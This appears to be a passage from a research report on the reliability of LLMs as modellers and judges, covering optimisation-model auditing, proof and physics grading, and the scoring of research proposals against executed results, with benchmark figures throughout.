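The first test checks whether the mathematical model represents the description (this report's "working model"), and the second checks whether the code carries out the mathematical model ("execution"). Translating "exactly two" as "at most two" fails the first test, and leaving a constraint out of the code fails the second. If the code copies an error in the mathematics, the auditor should report only the original error, much as an examiner who carries an error forward penalises it only once.

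A coordinating agent sends each case to specialists for the objective, variables, constraints and code. The specialists search for 83 types of fault, and a final step removes duplicates and ranks the findings. Li, Guo and colleagues compared this system with a single LLM call given the same list of faults.

| Test | Single call | *OptArgus* |
|---|---|---|
| 484 correct outputs: share with no false alarm | 48.3% | 85.3% |
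| 1,266 outputs with one planted fault: first finding in the right category | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| The same outputs: first finding is the exact fault | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| 6,292 LLM outputs: F1 score for detecting a fault | 0.521 | 0.617 |

(The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of faults found, and 1 is perfect.)

Dividing the work helps most by reducing false alarms. This fits the idea that LLM judges do better when told to check particular things, although the single call had the same list and still flagged more than half of the correct outputs. *OptArgus* flags about one correct output in seven, and its first finding names the exact fault less than half the time. It is more useful for choosing which outputs an expert should read than for assigning final scores.

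The experts found faults with the variables in 1,126 LLM outputs, the code in 675, the constraints in 571 and the objective in only 92, and some outputs had more than one kind of fault. One example of a variable fault is allowing fractions of something that comes only in whole units. Code was the weakest stage in the modelling contests, but here faults in the mathematical model were more common than faults in the code.

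Experts can also assess the model separately from the code by judging the mathematics first. Otherwise, working code could make a doubtful model look better. Three experts followed this order for 128 outputs in *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on problems with uncertain data. An ordinary LLM produced 8 wrong models in 64 attempts, and the paper's own system, AutoREM, produced 1 in 64.

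### Tests with different data

Another remedy is to test a model as programmers test software, since the missing cushion limit shows up when the data change. If the profit on a chair rises from $20 to $35, the workshop should make 1 table and 7 chairs and earn $275. The model without the limit returns a plan for 8 chairs and a profit of $280. A test that checks the plan against the number of cushions would catch this error even if the true optimum were unknown.

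Zadorojniy and colleagues have LLM agents write such tests from the description. One agent defines the form a solution must take, so that the same tests can run on models with different variables. Another writes the tests, and a third builds a model to try them on. A fourth makes *mutants*, copies of that model with a deliberate error, such as a limit of 7 where the original has 8. A mutant that fails the tests is "killed", and the share of mutants killed measures how good the tests are.

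Zadorojniy and colleagues also show why tests miss some errors. Suppose a model has *m* constraints, of which *d* are binding, meaning that the best plan uses them to the limit. If the tests check only that the original optimum is unchanged, and changing a binding constraint always disturbs it, they will catch a random change to one constraint with a probability of at least *d*/*m*. In the workshop, two of the three resource limits are binding, so this probability is at least 2/3. Only a change to the cushion limit, which is not binding, can go undetected.

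On about 100 problems, the tests caught 76% of mutants (models with one deliberately introduced error) when OpenAI's o1-preview ran every agent, and 69% when the weaker GPT-4o built the models. Nine models gave answers that differed from the benchmark's. Seven of these models were correct, and the tests rejected two of them along with the two wrong ones. The same LLM usually writes the tests and the trial model, so if it misreads the problem description, it may build the same mistake into both.

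### Equivalent models that look different

Two correct models can have different variables as well as different constraints. Instead of choosing how many tables and chairs to make, the workshop could look for the lowest total value of its resources that is consistent with the profits. With *u* as the value of an hour of carpentry, *v* an hour of painting and *w* a cushion, the model is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise}\quad & 10u+8v+7w\\ \text{subject to}\quad & 2u+v\ge 30,\quad u+v+w\ge 20,\quad u,v,w\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

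This is the *dual* of the original model. Its optimum is also 180, at *u* = *v* = 10 and *w* = 0, so it would pass the value check but fail a comparison of coefficients. Whether it should pass depends on the task, because it gives prices, and the workshop needs a further step to get a production plan.

*FLARE* (Robbins, Lawless and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. A solver may return several small loops instead of one tour unless the model rules them out. One standard model does this with a constraint for every subset of cities, which makes more than a million constraints for 20 cities. Another numbers the cities in order of visit and needs only a few hundred constraints. Both models are correct, but *ORGEval* would classify them as different.

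An earlier method, EquivaMap, uses an LLM to find a way to translate a solution of one model into a solution of the other, then checks whether the translated solution is optimal. It accepts the workshop model with profits in cents. But it checks only one set of data, so with 7 cushions it would also accept the model without a cushion limit, because that model's plan of 2 tables and 6 chairs is optimal for the original too.

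*FLARE* tries to prove that two models are equivalent for all possible data. An LLM agent translates both models into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The agent must then show how the data, feasible solutions and objective values of one model correspond to those of the other. The proof would fail for the workshop model that omits the cushion limit, because a plan for 6 chairs has no counterpart in the model with the limit when there are only 4 cushions. *SOVER* (2026) has a similar aim but uses a solver for logical and arithmetic conditions.

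Robbins and colleagues tested *FLARE* on 20 problems with 109 formulations, and it correctly classified every formulation in the computationally hard subset. It also exposed five invalid constraints and four faulty reformulations that checks on particular data had missed. The constraints came from EvoCut, a system in which LLMs propose extra constraints to speed up the solver, and the reformulations came from another project. One of the EvoCut constraints forbids three-city loops through the first city. This is harmless with four or more cities, but with exactly three it forbids every possible tour.

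If the agent translates a model into Lean incorrectly, the computer will correctly check a proof about the wrong model. If the agent finds no proof, the models may still be equivalent. A cheaper version, FLARE-NL, gives an LLM the same definition of equivalence and asks for a verdict without a proof. It matched *FLARE*'s accuracy on this benchmark, which suggests that much of the accuracy comes from having a precise definition.

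### When the solver reports "optimal"

A solver returns the status OPTIMAL when it has found the best solution to the model it received, whether or not that model fits the problem. The workshop model with no cushion limit and the one with 12 hours of carpentry would both get this status.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, ran 11 LLMs on 561 problems, a total of 6,171 evaluations. The program returned the correct objective value in 4,264 (69.1%). The solver reported OPTIMAL in 4,602, so 338 of those results were wrong. Most other failures were easier to notice, because the LLM produced no usable program, the code crashed or the solver stopped without an optimum.

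The LLMs rank differently by number of OPTIMAL results than by correct values. Three pairs of adjacent LLMs swap places, and the other five keep their positions.

| LLM | OPTIMAL results | Correct values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 478 | 442 |
| GPT-5.5 | 470 | 447 |
| GLM-5.1 | 430 | 390 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 421 | 394 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 369 | 313 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 348 | 315 |

The gaps in correct values are only 5, 4 and 2 problems out of 561, so a fresh set of programs could reverse them. The 69.1% figure measures execution accuracy, so it may include models whose faults did not affect the value.

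A correct value is also weak evidence that the LLM chose a good formulation, which is the part of the task closest to strategy. For comparison, Li, Huang and colleagues had LLM agents write a reference program for each problem using an established modelling technique, and human experts reviewed it. One problem assigns departments to cities, given the cost of communication between departments. GPT-5.5's program and the reference program reached the same optimum, but GPT-5.5's model used 5,472 yes-or-no variables, compared with 288 in the reference model, and took the solver about 178 times as long. For every LLM, most of the programs with correct values ran more slowly than the reference programs.

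Checking whether the LLM used the reference program's technique would not be a fair test of strategy either. On a problem about allocating production technologies, Gemini modelled the allocations directly, while the reference program used resource prices, as in the workshop's dual. Both programs found the same optimum. Gemini's took 16.18 seconds to build and solve its model, and the reference program took 16.27.

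## Proofs and physics solutions: partial credit for the right idea

A proof written in ordinary language can't be run the way a solver runs an optimisation model, so someone has to read it and decide whether each step follows from the ones before. Mathematics olympiads, which are contests for strong school students, usually mark proofs from 0 to 7, so a contestant who finds the key idea but doesn't finish scores more than one who finds nothing. LLM judges that mark proofs or physics solutions in this way have to decide how many marks to give a good idea when a later step fails.

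### How a rubric divides seven points

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected 145 problems from six contests and had three LLMs each write a proof for every problem, 435 proofs in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem, listing checkpoints that earn points, observations that earn none, and point deductions. It was instructed to reserve at least 4 of the 7 points for the main idea and the critical steps.

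One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) concerns a polynomial *P* of degree *n* with no repeated roots and with *P*(0) ≠ 0. For some smaller number *k*, every polynomial of degree *k* that divides *P* has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that *P* has a nonreal root. The reference proof assumes that all roots are real and reaches a contradiction in four steps.

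| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Show that it is enough to consider *n* = *k* + 1 | 1 |
| Remove one root at a time to get *n* smaller polynomials. Each has a zero among its *n* − 2 middle coefficients, so two of them have a zero in the same position | 2 |
| Deduce that removing both of those roots leaves a polynomial with two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove that a polynomial with two zero coefficients in a row cannot have roots that are all real and distinct | 2 |

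Some deductions cap the score at 3 points for a proof that stops after the second checkpoint, and at 5 for one with a flawed argument for the last checkpoint. A proof with a minor gap loses one point. Stating a relevant theorem, trying particular examples or noting that no root is zero earns no points.

The zero-credit list stops a contestant from earning points just for naming a strategy. Experts who reviewed the LLM's drafts complained that many gave points for merely stating a lemma or a formula, and called this the most important fault to fix.

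A proof with a flawed last step can earn 5 out of 7 points without proving the theorem. Like exam marks, those points measure progress and don't mean the result is safe to use.

If a problem has several valid approaches, the scheme lists separate checkpoints for each and counts only the highest-scoring approach. Otherwise, a contestant could combine points from the beginnings of two unfinished proofs. Ma and colleagues also told their human markers to treat the scheme as a guide and to give credit for valid methods it did not list.

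Partial credit makes it easier to choose between imperfect proofs. In a separate test, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and different graders each selected one proof per problem. The proofs ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a grader that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect". Always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. Part of ProofGrader's advantage may come from its marking scheme and repeated runs rather than from its finer scale.

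### Grading without a reference

Three experts marked the 435 proofs. More than one expert marked 41% of them, and their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. (They could look at an AI-written judgement while marking, which may have pulled some of their marks towards an LLM's.)

Ma and colleagues then had six LLM judges mark the proofs with different amounts of help. The table shows how many points, out of 7, each judge's average mark was above or below the experts' average.

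| Judge | Problem and proof only | With reference proof | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Every judge graded too generously when it had neither a marking scheme nor a reference proof, and the marking scheme corrected this far better than the reference proof did. This fits the first section's hypothesis that judges give too much credit because errors take effort to find. A marking scheme lists the steps that matter, which a judge with only a reference proof has to work out.

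Adding the reference proof to the marking scheme raised the marks that all six judges gave. The reason is unclear, but a judge that has seen a complete proof may give an incomplete one credit for steps it leaves out.

ProofGrader runs o3 five times with both aids and takes the median as the final mark. Its marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average and were within one point of them on 77.7% of proofs.

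Without the aids, o3 over-scored weak proofs (worth 0 to 2 points) by 1.7 points on average. It gave strong proofs (worth 5 to 7) 0.8 points less than it did with the aids. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because an unsure grader will err upwards at the bottom of the scale and downwards at the top. But the average mark was also almost a full point too high, which uncertainty alone would not cause.

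Ma and colleagues also examined the 20 proofs on which o3's marks with and without the reference and the scheme differed most, by at least 4 points. In 80% of these cases, a polished proof contained a fundamental logical error. One proof used an inequality that fails for some of the numbers the problem allows. o3 found the error and gave 1 point when it had the reference and the scheme, but called the proof "essentially correct" and gave 7 when it didn't.

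The over-scoring was also worse on problems that o3 could not solve itself, averaging 1.4 points. A judge that doesn't know how the proof should go has little basis for assessing partial progress.

ProofGrader's accuracy depends partly on using the same marking scheme as the experts. The problem-specific rubrics for modelling contests share this weakness. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead of the experts' scheme, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 points, or to 1.20 if o3 had written the new scheme.

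### Slips that cost too much

Even with both aids, ProofGrader scored 10.8% of proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. Ma and colleagues inspected 50 proofs with large grading errors to find the causes.

Some low marks came from penalising one flaw twice. In one solution to a problem from the Putnam Competition, an undergraduate contest, an LLM analysed several cases correctly but gave a wrong final expression. A proof with an error like this can miss several checkpoints and also receive a deduction for a major error, which together can reduce its mark to 0 out of 7 despite substantial progress. This is the double counting described in the first section, but here it comes from combining checkpoints with deductions.

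In a geometry proof, o3 chose a valid coordinate approach but mislabelled a point. ProofGrader then treated every later statement about angles and lines as unjustified. An expert would recognise the slip and read on, because correcting the label fixes everything that follows.

ProofGrader also marked down solutions that began with a failed attempt and then started again. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote some incorrect equations, restarted and produced a valid proof. Human markers assess the final argument, but ProofGrader counted the abandoned one as well.

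The opposite mistake was to treat a fatal error as a small omission. One proof relied on the false claim that a certain function is never negative, so the whole argument fails. ProofGrader often treats such a claim as merely unjustified and gives partial credit.

In all these cases, the judge can identify the flaw and still misjudge how much of the proof depends on it. Mao and colleagues found the same weakness in judges of high-school answers. Stricter instructions don't help every judge. When o3 was told to follow the grading scheme literally, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.10 points because it began to under-score. The same instruction made Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini more accurate, since both had been scoring too high.

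### How accurate newer judges are

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on university mathematics. Five LLMs wrote proofs for 272 problems, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking them on a scale from 0 to 1. A proof with a fundamental logical failure gets 0.25, one with a flaw in presentation gets 0.9, and the pass mark is 0.9.

Seven LLM judges then marked the same proofs using rubrics that the experts had refined. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of them, while the experts passed 67.7%. Llama's average marks were up to 0.36 too high, or about 2.5 points out of 7, and those of Claude Opus 4.5 were up to 0.18 too high, or about 1.3 points. A good rubric doesn't always prevent generous marking, and even a small inflation can lift a failing proof over the pass mark.

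*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, an October 2026 study, started with correct solutions to the six problems of USAMO 2025 and inserted errors designed to lower the score by a certain number of points. The resulting 48 solutions read well and are mostly correct, so their flaws are hard to find.

They measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

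$O_{ij}$ is the number of proofs to which one marker gives *i* and the other gives *j*, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if their marks were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Squaring the differences makes large disagreements lower kappa much more than small ones. If one marker gives three proofs 0, 3 and 7, and the other gives them 1, 3 and 7, kappa is 0.98. If the second marker gives the first proof 5 instead of 1, kappa falls to 0.39.

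Two experts reached an agreement score of 0.76. No LLM judge reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53. On a single attempt with both aids, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.59 and marked 0.69 points too low on average, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.45 and marked 1.35 points too high. Some small models, including GPT-5-mini, agreed with the experts less when they had the reference solution because they could not follow it.

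In another method, the LLM judge writes a defence of every possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair the defences are, returning more often to the promising ones. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa to 0.63 and cut its average over-scoring to 0.34 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's kappa rose only to 0.66.

The sample is only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between judges mean little. The strongest models of late 2026 are also newer than these judges and may grade better. LLMs have become very good at writing proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on USAMO 2026. A jury of LLMs marked those proofs, but the MathArena team reviewed every solution by hand because LLM judges have known biases.

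### Half marks in physics

A physics problem usually has a final answer that a program or a judge can check, so graders can score the answer and the working separately. *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) scores both for 18 LLMs on 11,586 olympiad-level problems. The *answer score* is the share of problems with a correct final answer. For the *process score*, an LLM judge splits the solution into its key steps and gives each one 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. Three judges mark every solution, and the final score is the average of their scores.

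A step that applies the right law but drops a minus sign could earn half a mark, while one that applies the wrong law would get nothing. Xu and colleagues use these two scores to separate execution slips from fundamental reasoning errors. The judges assess the LLM's steps without requiring them to match the reference solution, because many physics problems have more than one valid method.

The two scores disagree about which model is best.

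| Solver | Answer score | Process score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 33.7% | 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 49.6% |
| Prize-winning school students | 48.5% | 65.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 earned half a mark on 46% of its failed steps, the highest share of any model tested. It also had the highest share of cases in which everything was right until the last step, at 7.8%. The mistake there was typically in a number, a sign or the final simplification. Outcome scoring gives these solutions no credit.

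Conversely, Grok 4.2 gave the right answer on 33.7% of problems but completed every step correctly on only 21.8%. At least a third of its right answers therefore came with a step that the judges faulted, as with the optimisation models that return the right value despite an error.

In Xu and colleagues' review of 100 wrong solutions by Claude Opus 4.6, most of the failures were in the strategy or the working model of the problem. About two-thirds occurred because Claude misunderstood the physical situation, applied a law wrongly or misread the diagram. Algebra accounted for 18% and purely numerical errors for 6%. These results do not support reading a process score near 50% as a sign that an LLM understands the physics but calculates carelessly.

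### Four marks or one

Donaldson and colleagues describe a case in which an LLM and a human marker gave different scores to a physics solution with a wrong number. The question asked for the electric field between two plates 0.15 metres apart and the acceleration it produces, but the handwritten solution used 0.16 metres. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a minor numerical error, carried it forward and gave 4 out of 5. The human marker gave 1 out of 5.

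The field between parallel plates is the voltage divided by the separation, and a charged particle's acceleration is proportional to the field. If the voltage were 300 volts, the correct field would be 2,000 volts per metre, but the solution would give 1,875. It would also give an electron's acceleration as 3.3 × 10¹⁴ metres per second squared instead of 3.5 × 10¹⁴. Both results are about 6% too low.

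The argument for a score of 4 is that the student chose the right formulas and used them correctly. Correcting one digit would fix the whole solution without changing the plan. A score of 1 would also give this student the same score as someone who wrote down the first formula and stopped.

The argument for a mark of 1 is that the question gave the separation, so the student did not have to calculate it. The substitution, the field and the acceleration are all wrong. If the marks are for correct values, the student has earned only the one for choosing the formula. A mark of 4 would put this solution one point below a perfect one, though both of its numerical results are wrong.

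SQA's rules would probably give a mark in between. Suppose the field is worth three marks and the acceleration two. The student loses two of the first three marks for the wrong substitution, but can use the wrong field in the next part and earn both marks there, for a total of three out of five. If the field is only an intermediate value within a single part, the student also loses later marks under SQA's rules, so the total is lower. The total therefore depends partly on how the examiner divides the question.

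A mark of 4 reflects the student's understanding better than a mark of 1. But Donaldson and colleagues point out that another human marker might have used different criteria, so the case shows that a mark scheme needs to state how many marks to deduct for a wrong substitution, not that the LLM was wrong.

Markers agreed more closely when an error left less room for interpretation. In one mechanics question, a student omitted a required transformation, and every LLM judge gave 7 out of 13, with the same marks for each part. The hardest solutions to mark contain a wrong step followed by work that would be correct if that step were correct.

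Newer LLM judges give less credit to worthless solutions. Donaldson and colleagues had LLMs mark typed solutions using a mark scheme, then fitted a straight line relating each LLM's marks to the human marks. For a solution that a human gave zero, the line predicts a mark of 88% from OpenAI's o1, 31% from GPT-5.1 and 2% from DeepSeek-V3.2. However, o1 marked three solutions at once, which may have made its marks less precise. Gemini 3 Pro's marks were closest to the human marks overall, differing by 7.6 percentage points on average.

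### What a reference solution changes

Giving LLM judges the correct solution makes them less likely to give physics answers too much credit, but not less likely to give too little. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* tested this on GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 questions from school exams and textbooks. Five LLM judges marked each answer with and without the official solution, and the researchers examined the cases in which all five disagreed with the human markers.

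| All five judges agree on | Human mark | Without solution | With solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks | Zero | 13 | 2 |
| Zero | Full marks | 9 | 12 |

One question asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 multiplied the water pressure by the area but left out the air pressure above the water. The approach was sound and the arithmetic correct, but the omission made the answer 4.2 million newtons instead of 28 million. All five judges gave the solution full marks. A judge that can see the correct answer has an obvious reason to recheck the solution.

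The two remaining errors show the limits of this help. In one, GPT-3.5 calculated the force on the wrong surface of a wine jug and got about 5,882 newtons, close to the correct 5,760. In the other, the official solution gave an example of an acceptable explanation but did not state how precise an answer had to be, and the judges accepted a vague one.

Under-crediting has a different cause. The judges rejected an answer of 9.361 yards where the textbook had rounded to 9.4. They also rejected a reasonable estimate of how many books a library could hold. The physics in these answers was right, so there was no error for a reference solution to reveal. A reference could even lead the judge to reject more correct answers by giving it a narrower template to match.

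The rise from 9 to 12 is too small to prove much by itself. The judges' instructions also changed, since only those with the solution were told to be strict about what earned credit. But the averages show a similar asymmetry, with nearly all the benefit coming from answers that had something wrong in them. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the judges' combined mark was too low by 7.9% of the available marks without the solution and 8.4% with it. The study's overall averages imply that the error on the other 499 answers fell from about 19% to 8%.

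The result may not apply to longer work, because all 13 over-credited answers were to one-mark numerical questions, where the solution gives a number to compare. A reference proof gives an argument instead, and it helped judges of olympiad proofs much less than a list of the marks for each step.

Judges also follow a reference solution when it is wrong. When the physics researchers corrupted the official solutions, for example by changing a sign or multiplying a value by ten, the judges' combined error was 32% of the available marks, compared with 13% when they had no solution. On five questions worth several marks, all five judges gave zero to a fully correct answer because it did not match the corrupted solution.

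## Research proposals scored before and after they are carried out

Unlike an answer to a physics problem, a research proposal can't be checked against a correct answer until someone runs the experiments, so reviewers who score proposals are grading an untested strategy. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested how well such scores hold up. They had researchers carry out proposals that experts had already scored, then had other experts score the results.

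The proposals came from the team's earlier comparison of ideas from human experts with ideas from an LLM agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The proposals covered seven topics in natural language processing, and all suggested new ways to prompt LLMs.

Forty-three researchers completed the study. Each chose some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of those topics, without learning whether a person or an LLM had written it. People had written 19 of the ideas, and the LLM had written 24. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, read the papers and code. Each project got four or five reviews.

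### What happened to the scores

Reviewers scored the ideas from 1 to 10 at both stages. The last column shows how much more the scores fell for the LLM's ideas than for the human ones.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | LLM ideas, before | LLM ideas, after | Extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
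| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

The extra fall is statistically significant on every metric. A *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups really behaved alike. After correcting for testing several metrics at once, the *p*-values range from 0.001 for excitement to 0.025 for novelty.

However, the extra fall is the sum of the LLM ideas' lead before execution and their deficit afterwards. For excitement, the lead was 1.25 points and the deficit was 0.59. Si and colleagues tested each difference with a *t*-test, which compares the averages of two groups. The lead was significant on all four metrics (*p*-values from 0.001 to 0.035), but the deficit was not significant on any of them (0.175 to 0.586). So the study is good evidence that the LLM's ideas lost their lead, but weak evidence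 that they turned out worse than the human ones.

In a different test in the paper, the human ideas score significantly higher after execution on everything except novelty. That test treats all 181 reviews as separate data points, which overstates the evidence, because reviews of the same project are based on the same results. Si and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say they lack the statistical power to confirm a difference in the final scores.

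Luck could also have played a part. Ideas chosen for high scores on a noisy test tend to score lower the next time (*regression to the mean*). This effect should be small here, because the team assigned ideas at random instead of picking the top scorers, and averaging over 24 ideas cancels much of the noise. The LLM's ideas as a group could still have been lucky in the first round, most plausibly on novelty and the overall score, where the *p*-value for their lead was 0.035. Luck is a poor explanation for their lead on effectiveness, where the *p*-value was 0.001.

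### Did the better proposals become better projects?

The table shows how well reviewers' scores for ideas before execution predicted the scores afterward, measured as a correlation where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| LLM ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |

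None of these correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero, even the −0.32 for excitement. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation would need a magnitude above about 0.40 with 24 ideas, or 0.46 with 19.

Disagreement between reviewers also hides real relationships. If $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the shares of the variation in the two sets of scores that reflect real differences between ideas, then

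$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}.$$

If half the variation in scores at each stage were noise, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. Proposal scores may therefore still be useful, but these results give no reason to rely on a few reviewers to pick the best of several proposals.

### Proposal scores as forecasts

A reviewer reading a proposal can't tell whether the method will beat existing ones, or by how much. Weak comparisons and high running costs are also hard to spot. The effectiveness score is a guess until the proposal is carried out and reviewers can base the score on the results.

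Many reviewers dealt with this by assuming success. One wrote of an LLM idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Suppose a project would deserve a 7 if its method worked and a 3 if it didn't, and the chance of success is *q*. A proper forecast of its score is

$$7q+3(1-q),$$

which is 4.2 when *q* is 0.3. A reviewer who assumes success gives it a 7. Projects like this would then lose 2.8 points on average after execution, even though the reviewer was right about what a success would be worth.

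This habit alone would have lowered both groups' scores, but the human ideas kept nearly all of their effectiveness score. One possible explanation, which the study didn't test, is that experts tend to propose methods they have some practical reason to expect to work, while the LLM proposed methods that only sounded plausible.

Almost all reviewers of the executed projects considered the measured performance. They also found faults that reviewers of the proposals had missed, including unsuitable metrics and comparisons with only the simplest existing methods. One LLM-generated idea got a low overall score because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

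### A worse strategy or a harder one

The LLM's ideas may have been worse strategies than they looked, or they may have been sound strategies that were harder to carry out. Most of the evidence favours the first explanation. Reviewers gave projects based on LLM ideas and projects based on human ideas almost the same score for following the original idea faithfully (6.42 and 6.48 out of 10) and the same score for code quality. The researchers who carried out the LLM's ideas also knew their topics slightly better.

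The fall in novelty scores is some evidence for the same conclusion, since an idea doesn't become less original because it is hard to carry out. However, the overall score correlated highly with all the others after execution, so reviewers who saw poor results may have marked the project down on everything, including novelty.

Researchers spent an average of 94 hours carrying out each LLM idea and 113 hours on each human one. Si and colleagues attribute the difference to chance in a small sample, but the LLM ideas may have produced weaker results because less work went into them.

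Changes to the experiments explain a little of the fall in scores. Researchers made about three changes per idea to both the LLM's ideas and the human ones, but the kinds of change differed. They changed the metrics 13 times for the LLM's 24 ideas and 5 times for the 19 human ones. In six LLM ideas and no human ones, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. One of the six, on adapting answers to different cultures, had impressed a reviewer because native speakers would judge the results. In the finished project an LLM judged them instead, and a reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Leaving out all six ideas doesn't change the study's conclusions.

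Other changes repaired modelling errors in the proposals. One LLM idea relied on a dataset of ethical dilemmas that doesn't exist. Another planned a comparison with a technique that can't run on LLMs whose internals are hidden from the user. The researchers could fix both problems and keep the plans, so by the test used earlier in this report the faults lay in the working model, not the strategy. The final reviewers scored the repaired versions, which probably made the LLM's proposals look better than they were. An agent working alone from the same proposals might not have noticed the errors.

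Only one researcher carried out each idea, so a bad project could reflect a weak idea or poor execution. Giving each idea to several teams would better separate the two. If every team got poor results, the idea would be at fault, and if the results varied widely, execution would matter more.

The findings may not extend to research that needs large-scale training or data collection, because all the ideas had to be feasible within three months. They also describe one 2024 model, though its weakness was common at the time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) notes that early studies found LLM ideas highly novel but often less feasible than human ones. Newer models may propose better experiments.

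### LLMs as judges of proposals

An LLM that could pick the better of two proposals would save much of this work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether LLMs can do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. An LLM judge has to choose the proposal that this researcher preferred.

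Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues calculated this figure by comparing scores from people who had not taken part in the same discussion, often using a different person's score for each proposal. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The best of 19 LLMs, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose correctly on 60% of the 92 pairs of proposals. The others all scored within the range expected from guessing. Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would score about 60% on average. Fable 5 also improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48% to 60% on pairs and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, which is slightly stronger evidence.

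Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a score slightly below 50% may also come from guessing.

Some of the errors have an identifiable cause. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Judges were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the LLMs' explanations suggest that they often did. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

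The 77% human benchmark is also less solid than it looks. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The most common identified cause of disagreement, at 23%, was differing expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 17% came from one person misreading the proposal. Researchers were given 150 minutes to read and discuss 15 proposals, or 10 minutes each, while reviewers of the finished projects in the execution study spent 52.5 minutes on each review. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong argued that neither the people nor the LLMs in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion, since the LLMs wrote little and couldn't search the web.

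Nobody carried out the proposals in *TASTE*, so it measures agreement with experts rather than whether the preferred plan would have worked. Given the weak correlations in the execution study, an LLM could match expert opinion perfectly and still be poor at choosing projects.

### Checking plans against results

Another approach is to ask for a forecast and compare it with a known result. *Bio-Probe*, an internal OpenAI test that Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes, uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. A standard way to score such estimates is the *Brier score*,

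$$(f-o)^2,$$

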